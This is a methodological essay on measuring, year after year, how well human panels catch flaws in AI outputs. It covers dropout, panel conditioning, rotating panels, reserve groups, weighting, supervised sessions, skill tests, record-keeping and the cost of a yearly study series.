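Suppose that 60 of 100 panel members still check AI output themselves in their daily work and catch 60% of flaws unaided, while the other 40 have come to rely on AI review and catch 40%. The true average is 52%. If half of the 40 refuse to take part, the team measures 55%. Two years later, 70 of the 100 rely on AI review, so the true average has fallen to 46%. But if 60 of those 70 refuse, the team measures 55% again and reports no change.

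The example assumes that people who rely on AI review are worse at checking unaided. If they are mostly skilled people who want to save time, their refusal to take part would lower the measured rate instead. A team can find out which is true by testing everyone in the first round, before many refuse, and recording how they normally work.

Detection studies have one advantage over METR's design because the researchers choose the outputs, so participants can't hold back the tedious ones. Participants can still skip items or leave early, so the researchers should report results for everyone who started.

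#### What METR has done since

In February METR listed several ways to redesign the experiment, including shorter and better-paid sessions, and it has since tried others. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The same people answered for both dates, so a change of participants can't explain the rise. But they estimated the 2025 figure from memory, and the developers in the first experiment were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered work they had just finished. METR hopes to repeat the survey with the same participants, so that it would no longer have to rely on their memory for the earlier figure. It also expects experiments that forbid AI to become more expensive, because the extra effort of working without it keeps growing.

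METR's newest design drops the condition where participants work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program, so nobody could hold back a task. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

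The pilot compares two models in one group of people, as a detection study does when it shows a single sample outputs from several generations of models. It doesn't extend the earlier series, because it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working alone. Giving the same task to the same panel is also a problem, since returning participants would remember their earlier solution. Detection panels have this problem with anchor stimuli. One remedy is to prepare two matched sets of stimuli, show each half of the panel a different set in the first round, and swap the sets in the next.

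### Dropout and conditioning in survey panels

Survey researchers have run panels for decades, and they still lose many participants even when they spend heavily to keep them. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) reports that a panel of US voters interviewed monthly lost 36% of its members in less than a year. A study of American households that began in 1968 had lost nearly half of its original members by 1989, some of them through death.

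People who stay in a panel often differ from those who leave in the very thing researchers want to measure. For instance, politically engaged people are more likely to stay in the internet panel of the British Election Study. In a detection panel, people who are good at finding errors may be more likely to stay, especially when pay depends on correct judgements, as it did for the evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues. Deng and colleagues stress that researchers can't tell from the panel's own data whether dropout has biased the results. To find out, they need a *refreshment sample*, a group of new people who answer the same questions at the same time as a later round of the panel.

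Conditioning can make answers better or worse. According to the research organisation NORC, people may report more accurately once they have had time to think about a topic, but taking surveys can also change their attitudes and behaviour. In flaw detection, returning participants may flag more because they expect planted errors, and their sensitivity could rise with practice or fall with boredom.

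When people repeated the psychology tasks chosen by Chandler and colleagues, the average effect shrank by nearly a quarter. Conditioning can be hard to tell from dropout, however. In the survey behind official US unemployment figures, estimates differ depending on how many times people have already been interviewed. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) cites an analysis by Krueger, Mas and Niu in which an adjustment for people who did not respond accounted for more than a third of the growth in this difference after 1993. That part of the growth may have come from who answered rather than from repeated interviews.

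Researchers with a standing panel can measure conditioning by experiment. In 2019 and 2020, Pew Research Center gave some members of its panel several more surveys than others to see whether the extra exposure changed their answers. Bach and Eckman instead drew two random groups from the people eligible for a panel, invited one group to join, and compared the full groups, including invited people who did not take part. Because the invitations were random, selective dropout could not create the difference between the groups.

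Without independent samples for comparison, the number of rounds a person has completed is a poor measure of exposure. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* describes an Austrian panel that had no such samples. The researchers related failed attention checks, rushed answers and other signs of carelessness to how many of the 23 rounds each person had completed. But people who complete all 23 rounds may have been unusually conscientious from the start, which would hide any carelessness that the repetition caused.

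### The rotating panel

A *rotating panel* includes a refreshment sample in every round. A new group joins each round, and each participant leaves after a set number of rounds. First-time and returning participants judge the same outputs on the same dates, so the team can compare the two groups.

Suppose a team recruits 200 people in 2026 and another 200 in 2027, and each group takes part in two rounds. Of the first 200, only 120 return. These are the detection rates for flaws in the outputs of each year's models:

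| Group | 2026 round | 2027 round |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 who joined in 2026 | 60% | – |
| The 120 of them who returned | 63% | 60% |
| 200 newcomers who joined in 2027 | – | 50% |

The detection rate for everyone tested in 2026 was the same as the rate for those who returned in 2027. The 120 returning participants did 3 points worse than they had a year earlier. The rate for first-time participants was 10 points lower in 2027 than in 2026.

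In 2027, the returning participants scored 10 points higher than the newcomers. They had already scored 3 points above their own group's average in 2026, so selective dropout explains about 3 of the 10 points if that advantage stayed the same. The usual estimate of conditioning is the remaining 7 points. Okubo calls this method an entry-wave correction.

This calculation is reasonable for a national survey that draws each group at random from the same population. On a crowdwork platform, the people who joined in 2027 may be weaker than those who joined in 2026, which could explain some or all of the 7-point gap. If the team attributes the whole gap to conditioning and subtracts it from the returning participants' 60%, their rate falls from 63% to 53%. This 10-point fall is the same as the difference between the two groups of first-timers, so the team is again comparing one new sample with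 another, which the panel was supposed to avoid.

#### A reserve group

A detection team can solve this by adapting Bach and Eckman's idea. For example, it could sign up 400 people in 2026, test a random half, and pay the others a small fee to stay available. This reserve group would come from the 2026 pool but see its first test items in 2027.

Suppose 120 of the reserve group turn up in 2027 and catch 56% of the flaws. The returning participants catch 60%, which is 4 points more, and conditioning is the likely reason because chance decided who took the test in 2026. The other 3 points of the 7-point gap come from a change in composition, since the newcomers are weaker than the 2026 pool. Without conditioning, the returning participants would have gone from 63% to 56%. For people like them, detection therefore fell by 7 points, which is more than the fall in the panel's own results and less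 than the fall in the comparison of first-timers.

This works only if the two halves drop out in the same way. Only the half tested in 2026 knows how dull the test is, so the team should give both halves the same reminders and pay for the second round and check that similar numbers return. The 7 points also still include the effect of whatever people learned during the year, which the reserve group doesn't remove.

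#### What few returns do to precision

Following the same people usually gives a more precise estimate of change, because differences between individuals cancel out. But this advantage disappears if too few return. Suppose individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at 0.6 between the two rounds. With *m* returning participants, the standard error of their average change is 20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)/*m*). Two separate samples of 200 people each would give a standard error of 2.0 points.

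| Returning, out of 200 | Standard error of their change | Standard error of their gap from 200 newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 120 | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 80 | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 40 | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |

If fewer than 80 participants had returned, the team would have measured the change more precisely by recruiting a new sample. Keeping the same participants might still have been better, since a new sample brings back the problem of differences in who takes part. With METR's ten developers, the estimate was so imprecise that the interval included both a large speed-up and a moderate slowdown.

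Conditioning is even harder to measure. With 120 people in each group, the standard error of the gap between returning participants and the reserve is 2.6 points, so a 4-point effect is hard to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need about 390 people in each group in 2027. If 60% return, it would have to recruit about 650 for each group.

Larger samples don't reduce uncertainty about who dropped out. Okubo calculates how much the estimated effect of conditioning on those who return could vary if a team made no assumptions about dropout, even with unlimited data and newcomers from the same population. For normally distributed results, the range is 0.70 standard deviations wide when 80% return and 1.29 when 60% do. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 14 and 26 points, so raising the return rate from 60% to 80% nearly halves the range.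 Teams may therefore gain more by spending money on persuading participants to return than on recruiting more participants.

#### Keeping the mix of first-timers constant

A team that only wants the trend may not need to measure conditioning. If every round has the same proportions of first-timers and returning participants, and the effect of conditioning stays constant, it raises or lowers each round's average by the same amount and cancels out of the change between rounds. In the example, the proportions are the same from 2027 onwards, but everyone was new in 2026, so conditioning does not cancel out of the change from 2026 to 2027. The effect will also vary between rounds if practice on one model's errors helps people with a similar successor but not with a very different model.

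Okubo shows that when a team publishes only the combined average, nobody can later work out how conditioning contributed to it. Reporting separate results for first-timers and for people in their second or third round requires no extra resources. If newcomers join only every second or third round at regular intervals, researchers can't tell from the data whether the effect of conditioning levels off or keeps growing. Adding a group in every round lets them tell, under suitable assumptions about dropout.

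## Screening, weighting and supervised sessions

If a team no longer has the earlier outputs and can't reach the earlier participants, it can still choose new participants more carefully, adjust for measured differences afterwards, or watch people while they work.

### Recruiting to a fixed profile

Recruiting to fixed quotas, such as 100 chatbot users and 100 non-users, doesn't ensure that a team gets the same kind of people every time, because the kind of people who fit each quota changes. Weekly chatbot users, for example, were early adopters in 2023 but are ordinary people in 2026.

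Pew's surveys give a sense of the scale, since 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in 2023 and 44% in 2026. Suppose that the 18% catch 70% of flaws, the 26% who joined them later catch 55%, and the remaining 56% catch 45%, and that nobody's ability ever changes:

| | Users | Non-users | Everyone | Half users, half non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70% | 48% | 52% | 59% |
| 2026 | 61% | 45% | 52% | 53% |

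Both groups seem to get worse because the people who became users were worse at detection than the existing users but better than the remaining non-users. A series with equal quotas would wrongly show a fall of 6 points. Grouping people by when they began to use chatbots regularly is more stable, since someone who started in 2022 stays in that group. People's habits still change, though, and some will misremember when they started.

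Teams can also screen for skill. Recruitment platforms may not check what people say about themselves, so *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) gave applicants a programming task, a critical-thinking question and a request to describe a problem they had solved. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) paid Prolific workers £0.30 to take a three-minute screening test, which showed code as images to make chatbots harder to use. In a pilot with ten people, about 30% passed.

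A skill screen can become less effective even if its wording stays the same. Many software researchers screen participants with a set of questions from 2021, which ask, for example, what value a few lines of code return. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) warned that ChatGPT lets people who can't program answer such questions, and switched to tasks with free-text answers. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026) still used questions from the 2021 set.

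Suppose a fifth of the applicants to a study can program, and 90% of them pass the entry test. If 10% of the others pass by guessing, 69% of the people admitted can program. If 60% of the others pass by using chatbots, only 27% can. Two papers, one for each case, could truthfully report using the same entry test.

Identical screening rules can also admit different people on different platforms. When Xu and Malkin applied the same filters on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, 41% of participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Such addresses may mean that participants were working together.

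### Weighting

If both teams recorded the trait that differs, a researcher can *weight* the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more and the rest less. In this example, half of the first sample are professional programmers, but only a fifth of the second:

| | Professionals | Others | Unweighted | Weighted to half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 65% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
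| Second study | 60% | 40% | 44% | 50% |

Each professional in the second study counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and everyone else counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The fall shrinks from 11 points to 5, so the change in the mix accounts for the other 6. The arithmetic is the same as Kitagawa's, but weights can handle several traits at once. Weighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on a few people. With 200 participants in the second study, the weighted rate is only about as precise as an unweighted rate from 128.

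Weighting fails when the trait that matters is missing from the earlier records. In the earlier panel example, people who still checked AI output themselves caught 60% of flaws, and those who relied on AI review caught 40%. If the people who checked for themselves made up 80% of an early sample and 30% of a later one, the detection rates would be 56% and 46%. If the first team recorded only age and sex, the later team can't weight by whether people checked for themselves. If the two samples also match on age and sex, every weight is 1 and weighting doesn't remove the 10-point fall.

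The later team can still set limits if it records the trait itself. Weighting the later sample to match any early mix would give a rate between 40% and 60%. The early rate of 56% is within that range, so the change in the mix could explain the entire fall. If the early rate had been 75%, something else would have to have changed too.

Weighting can even create a false trend when a label's meaning has changed. In the chatbot example, the unweighted rate of 52% was correct in both years, but weighting the 2026 sample back to 18% users would lower that year's rate to 48%.

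### Supervised sessions

Neither screening nor weighting stops participants from getting help. In a supervised session, someone watches them, usually in a room with the researchers' computers. Supervision rules out most of the cheating that *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* lists for online tests, such as searching for answers, working with others or having someone else take the test.

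Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of *uplift studies*, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. The interviewees suggested three partial measures: lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and offering an "amnesty" afterwards in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty probably won't catch everyone, since most rule-breakers in the 2023 Prolific experiment did not admit to using a model.

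Before chatbots were common, supervision made a modest difference on average. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 49 studies with more than 100,000 people, in which unsupervised test-takers scored 0.20 standard deviations higher. The advantage came mostly from questions whose answers were easy to look up. If individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, that advantage would be 4 points. According to *Web-based and mixed-mode cognitive large-scale assessments in higher education*, the same meta-analysis suggests that people cheat even when their score has no consequences for them, as in most research.

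The gap may well be larger now. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) reports that 41 students on a Python course scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on take-home work with AI allowed than in supervised exams without it. But the homework and exams were different tasks, and homework is often easier, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from AI.

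#### The same task online and in person

Supervision also changes who takes part. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) compared Prolific workers with Brown University students who did the same reasoning task in person. In all but one condition, the students matched the reference answers about 10 to 20 percentage points more often. If access to outside help had been the main difference between the groups, the online workers should have done better. The researchers had expected the students to do well because Brown selects for academic ability and because Prolific workers may be tired from other tasks. If a series of detection studies moved from Prolific to a university laboratory, detection rates could rise by a similar amount with no change in the model or in anyone's skill.

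Some tasks show no gap between laboratory and online sessions. In *Evidence for a specific distortion in perceptual body image in eating disorders*, about half the participants were tested in a laboratory and half online, and the results did not differ. The task was perceptual, so looking things up would hardly have helped.

A laboratory doesn't always standardise how long pictures stay on screen, either. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people online and 20 in person the same questions about pictures, some of which were supposed to appear for 80 milliseconds. Online, nine in ten of these appeared for 80 to 85 milliseconds. In person, the range was 69 to 121 milliseconds, probably because eye-tracking software was running in the same browser.

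Observers can also affect the outcome. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), observers watched ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempt a three-day task and helped those who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what participants could do alone. Such studies can take months to plan and run. METR (2026), in its lessons from a biology trial, recommends a regular series of trials, ideally every six months, but says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff to run them, ahead of cost.

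A team can separate the effect of supervision from the effect of who attends by recruiting only people who are able to attend, then randomly assigning half to a supervised session and half to work at home. The difference between the two groups' detection rates combines the effect of outside help with any effect of being watched, such as closer attention.

### A skill test in every round

A team can check whether this year's participants are weaker than last year's by starting every round with a short skill test that participants take without help. Supervision doesn't reveal such a difference. In a study of code review, the test might consist of small programs in which people have planted bugs. If detection falls while skill scores stay the same, harder outputs are the more likely cause.

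When both the detection rate and the average skill score fall, the team can estimate how much of the drop in detection comes from weaker participants. Suppose detection falls from 60% to 50% and the average skill score falls from 70% to 60%. If, within each round, people who score 10 points higher on the skill test have detection rates 5 points higher, weaker participants explain about 5 points of the 10-point drop in detection.

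That estimate is probably too low, because luck affects scores on a short test and makes the link between skill and detection look weaker than it is. If 60% of the variation in scores reflects differences in skill, the corrected figure is 5/0.6, or about 8 points. A team can estimate this percentage by checking how well people's scores on one half of the test predict their scores on the other.

Like anchors, test questions can leak if a team reuses them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) drew its test from a pool of 24 questions so that it could retest the same people later from the same pool. But the questions came from LinkedIn's skill assessments, which chatbots may already have been trained on, so a long series of tests would need a larger, secret pool.

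Chatbot use can distort results even on a new test. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how long students took on mathematics word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, and on problems with graphs, which were harder. In unsupervised tests, time on word problems fell by about 1.1% a quarter relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release, or nearly 12% in total. In supervised tests, the difference stayed flat. A detection team can look for the same pattern in its own skill test, although chatbots now have much less trouble with graphs.

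If participants get help with the short test but not with the longer main task, they will seem more skilled than before. The team will then expect them to catch more flaws than they can, and will conclude that the new outputs are harder to check than they really are.

### What to record

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments in which researchers randomly assign who may use AI. Under these guidelines, researchers should define their participants by expertise and AI literacy and measure both beforehand. They should also track which tools people actually use, report results with and without excluded participants, and share individual data. The paper describes several threats to such experiments, including a developer updating the model mid-study, participants improving with practice, and people in the group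 without AI using public tools anyway.

In a randomised trial, practice affects both groups, so much of its effect cancels out. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be tested in 2022 or 2026, so following the guidelines will make a series easier to correct but won't remove the need for correction. Nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a report that compares a model with people should describe how the evaluators recruited the participants, how much time they were allowed and what resources they could use. For full credit, it should also state how the evaluators motivated them and how long they actually took. An appendix on uplift studies warns that control groups with ordinary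 internet access may encounter AI through search engines or use chatbots after hours. Flaw-detection studies that let people look things up have the same problem, because searching the web gives people much more help now than it did in 2022.

Many papers omit basic facts about human testing. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering. Fifty-two reported no human results, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. Yet in Kang and colleagues' own experiment, accuracy on the same questions varied by 14 points depending on how long people saw the picture and whether they read the question first.

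Neither set of guidance was written for detection studies. A team that wants others to be able to compare results with its own should keep at least these records:

| Record | Use in a later comparison |
|---|---|
| Dates of recruitment and testing | Shows which chatbots and platform rules existed at the time |
| Platform, filters, pay, and numbers screened, admitted and excluded | Lets a later team recruit in the same way, or see that it can't |
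| When people began using chatbots, how often they use them and for what | Allows weighting by more than a label that changes its meaning |
| Work experience, past participation and skill-test answers | Helps to separate weaker participants from harder outputs |
| Rules about outside help, tools available, and logs or admissions of AI use | Shows how much help people may have had |
| Exact instructions, order of items, time limits and time taken | Allows an exact repeat |
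| Outputs, model versions and a dated answer key | Provides anchors |
| Every response to flawed and sound outputs, including those of excluded people | Gives false alarm rates and lets others apply a different exclusion rule |

### An affordable yearly series

The following design combines these controls with repeated outputs and a rotating panel. Each participant takes a ten-minute skill test and then judges 18 outputs, half of them flawed. Twelve of the outputs come from current models and six from earlier rounds. In the first year, those six come from older models instead, so that the mixture looks similar every year. Returning participants never see an output they have already judged.

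| Part | Size each year | Bias it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| First-time participants, recruited online under the same rules | 200 | Panel conditioning and dropout, since neither affects first-timers |
| Participants returning from the previous year | About 120, from the second year | Changes in who takes part |
| Repeated outputs | 6 of each person's 18 | Any change in participants that affects old and new outputs equally |
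| Sound outputs | 9 of each person's 18 | Growing suspicion or trust |
| Skill test | 12 questions from a secret pool | Weaker or stronger participants |
| Questions about work and AI use, for weighting | Everyone | Changes in the mix of recorded traits |
| Local participants, randomly assigned to a supervised room or to their homes | 60 in each group | Outside help |

This is larger than most uplift studies, with about 440 people a year. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

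Choosing the outputs takes as much care as choosing the people. Suppose the team prepares 240 new outputs a year, 120 of them flawed, and gives each person a random selection that includes six of the flawed ones. If individual detection rates on those six have a standard deviation of 24 points, comparing 200 first-timers with the previous year's 200 has a standard error of 2.4 points. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of outputs adds a standard error of 2.6 points. The combined standard error is about 3.5 points, which would give the team an 80% chance of detecting a yearly change of 10 points. Smaller changes would show up only over several years. Doubling the number of participants would help only partly, because it wouldn't reduce the error from the choice of outputs.

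The comparison between the room and home is less precise, with a standard error of nearly 4 points when all nine flawed outputs count. It could reliably detect a gap of about 11 points, which is roughly the gap in the earlier example when three in ten participants consulted a model. To detect a smaller gap, the team would have to combine several years of data.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 fact-checkers from a pre-qualified Prolific pool earned £15 an hour and took about 53 minutes on average to answer 18 questions. At that rate, an online session with the skill test would cost about £16 per person, or £5,100 for 320 people. Paying all 120 local participants £40, so that both groups have the same incentive, adds £4,800. If 30% of applicants pass a £0.30 screen, finding 200 newcomers adds £200. Payments to participants would therefore total roughly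 £10,000 a year. This excludes platform fees, staff, the room and the expert work of establishing which of the 240 outputs are flawed. The expert work could easily cost more than the participants.

A team with less money could run the supervised comparison every second year. If it had to drop a part, it should drop the returning participants first, because the repeated outputs also reveal changes in who takes part. Even the smallest version should keep the sound outputs and the full records.
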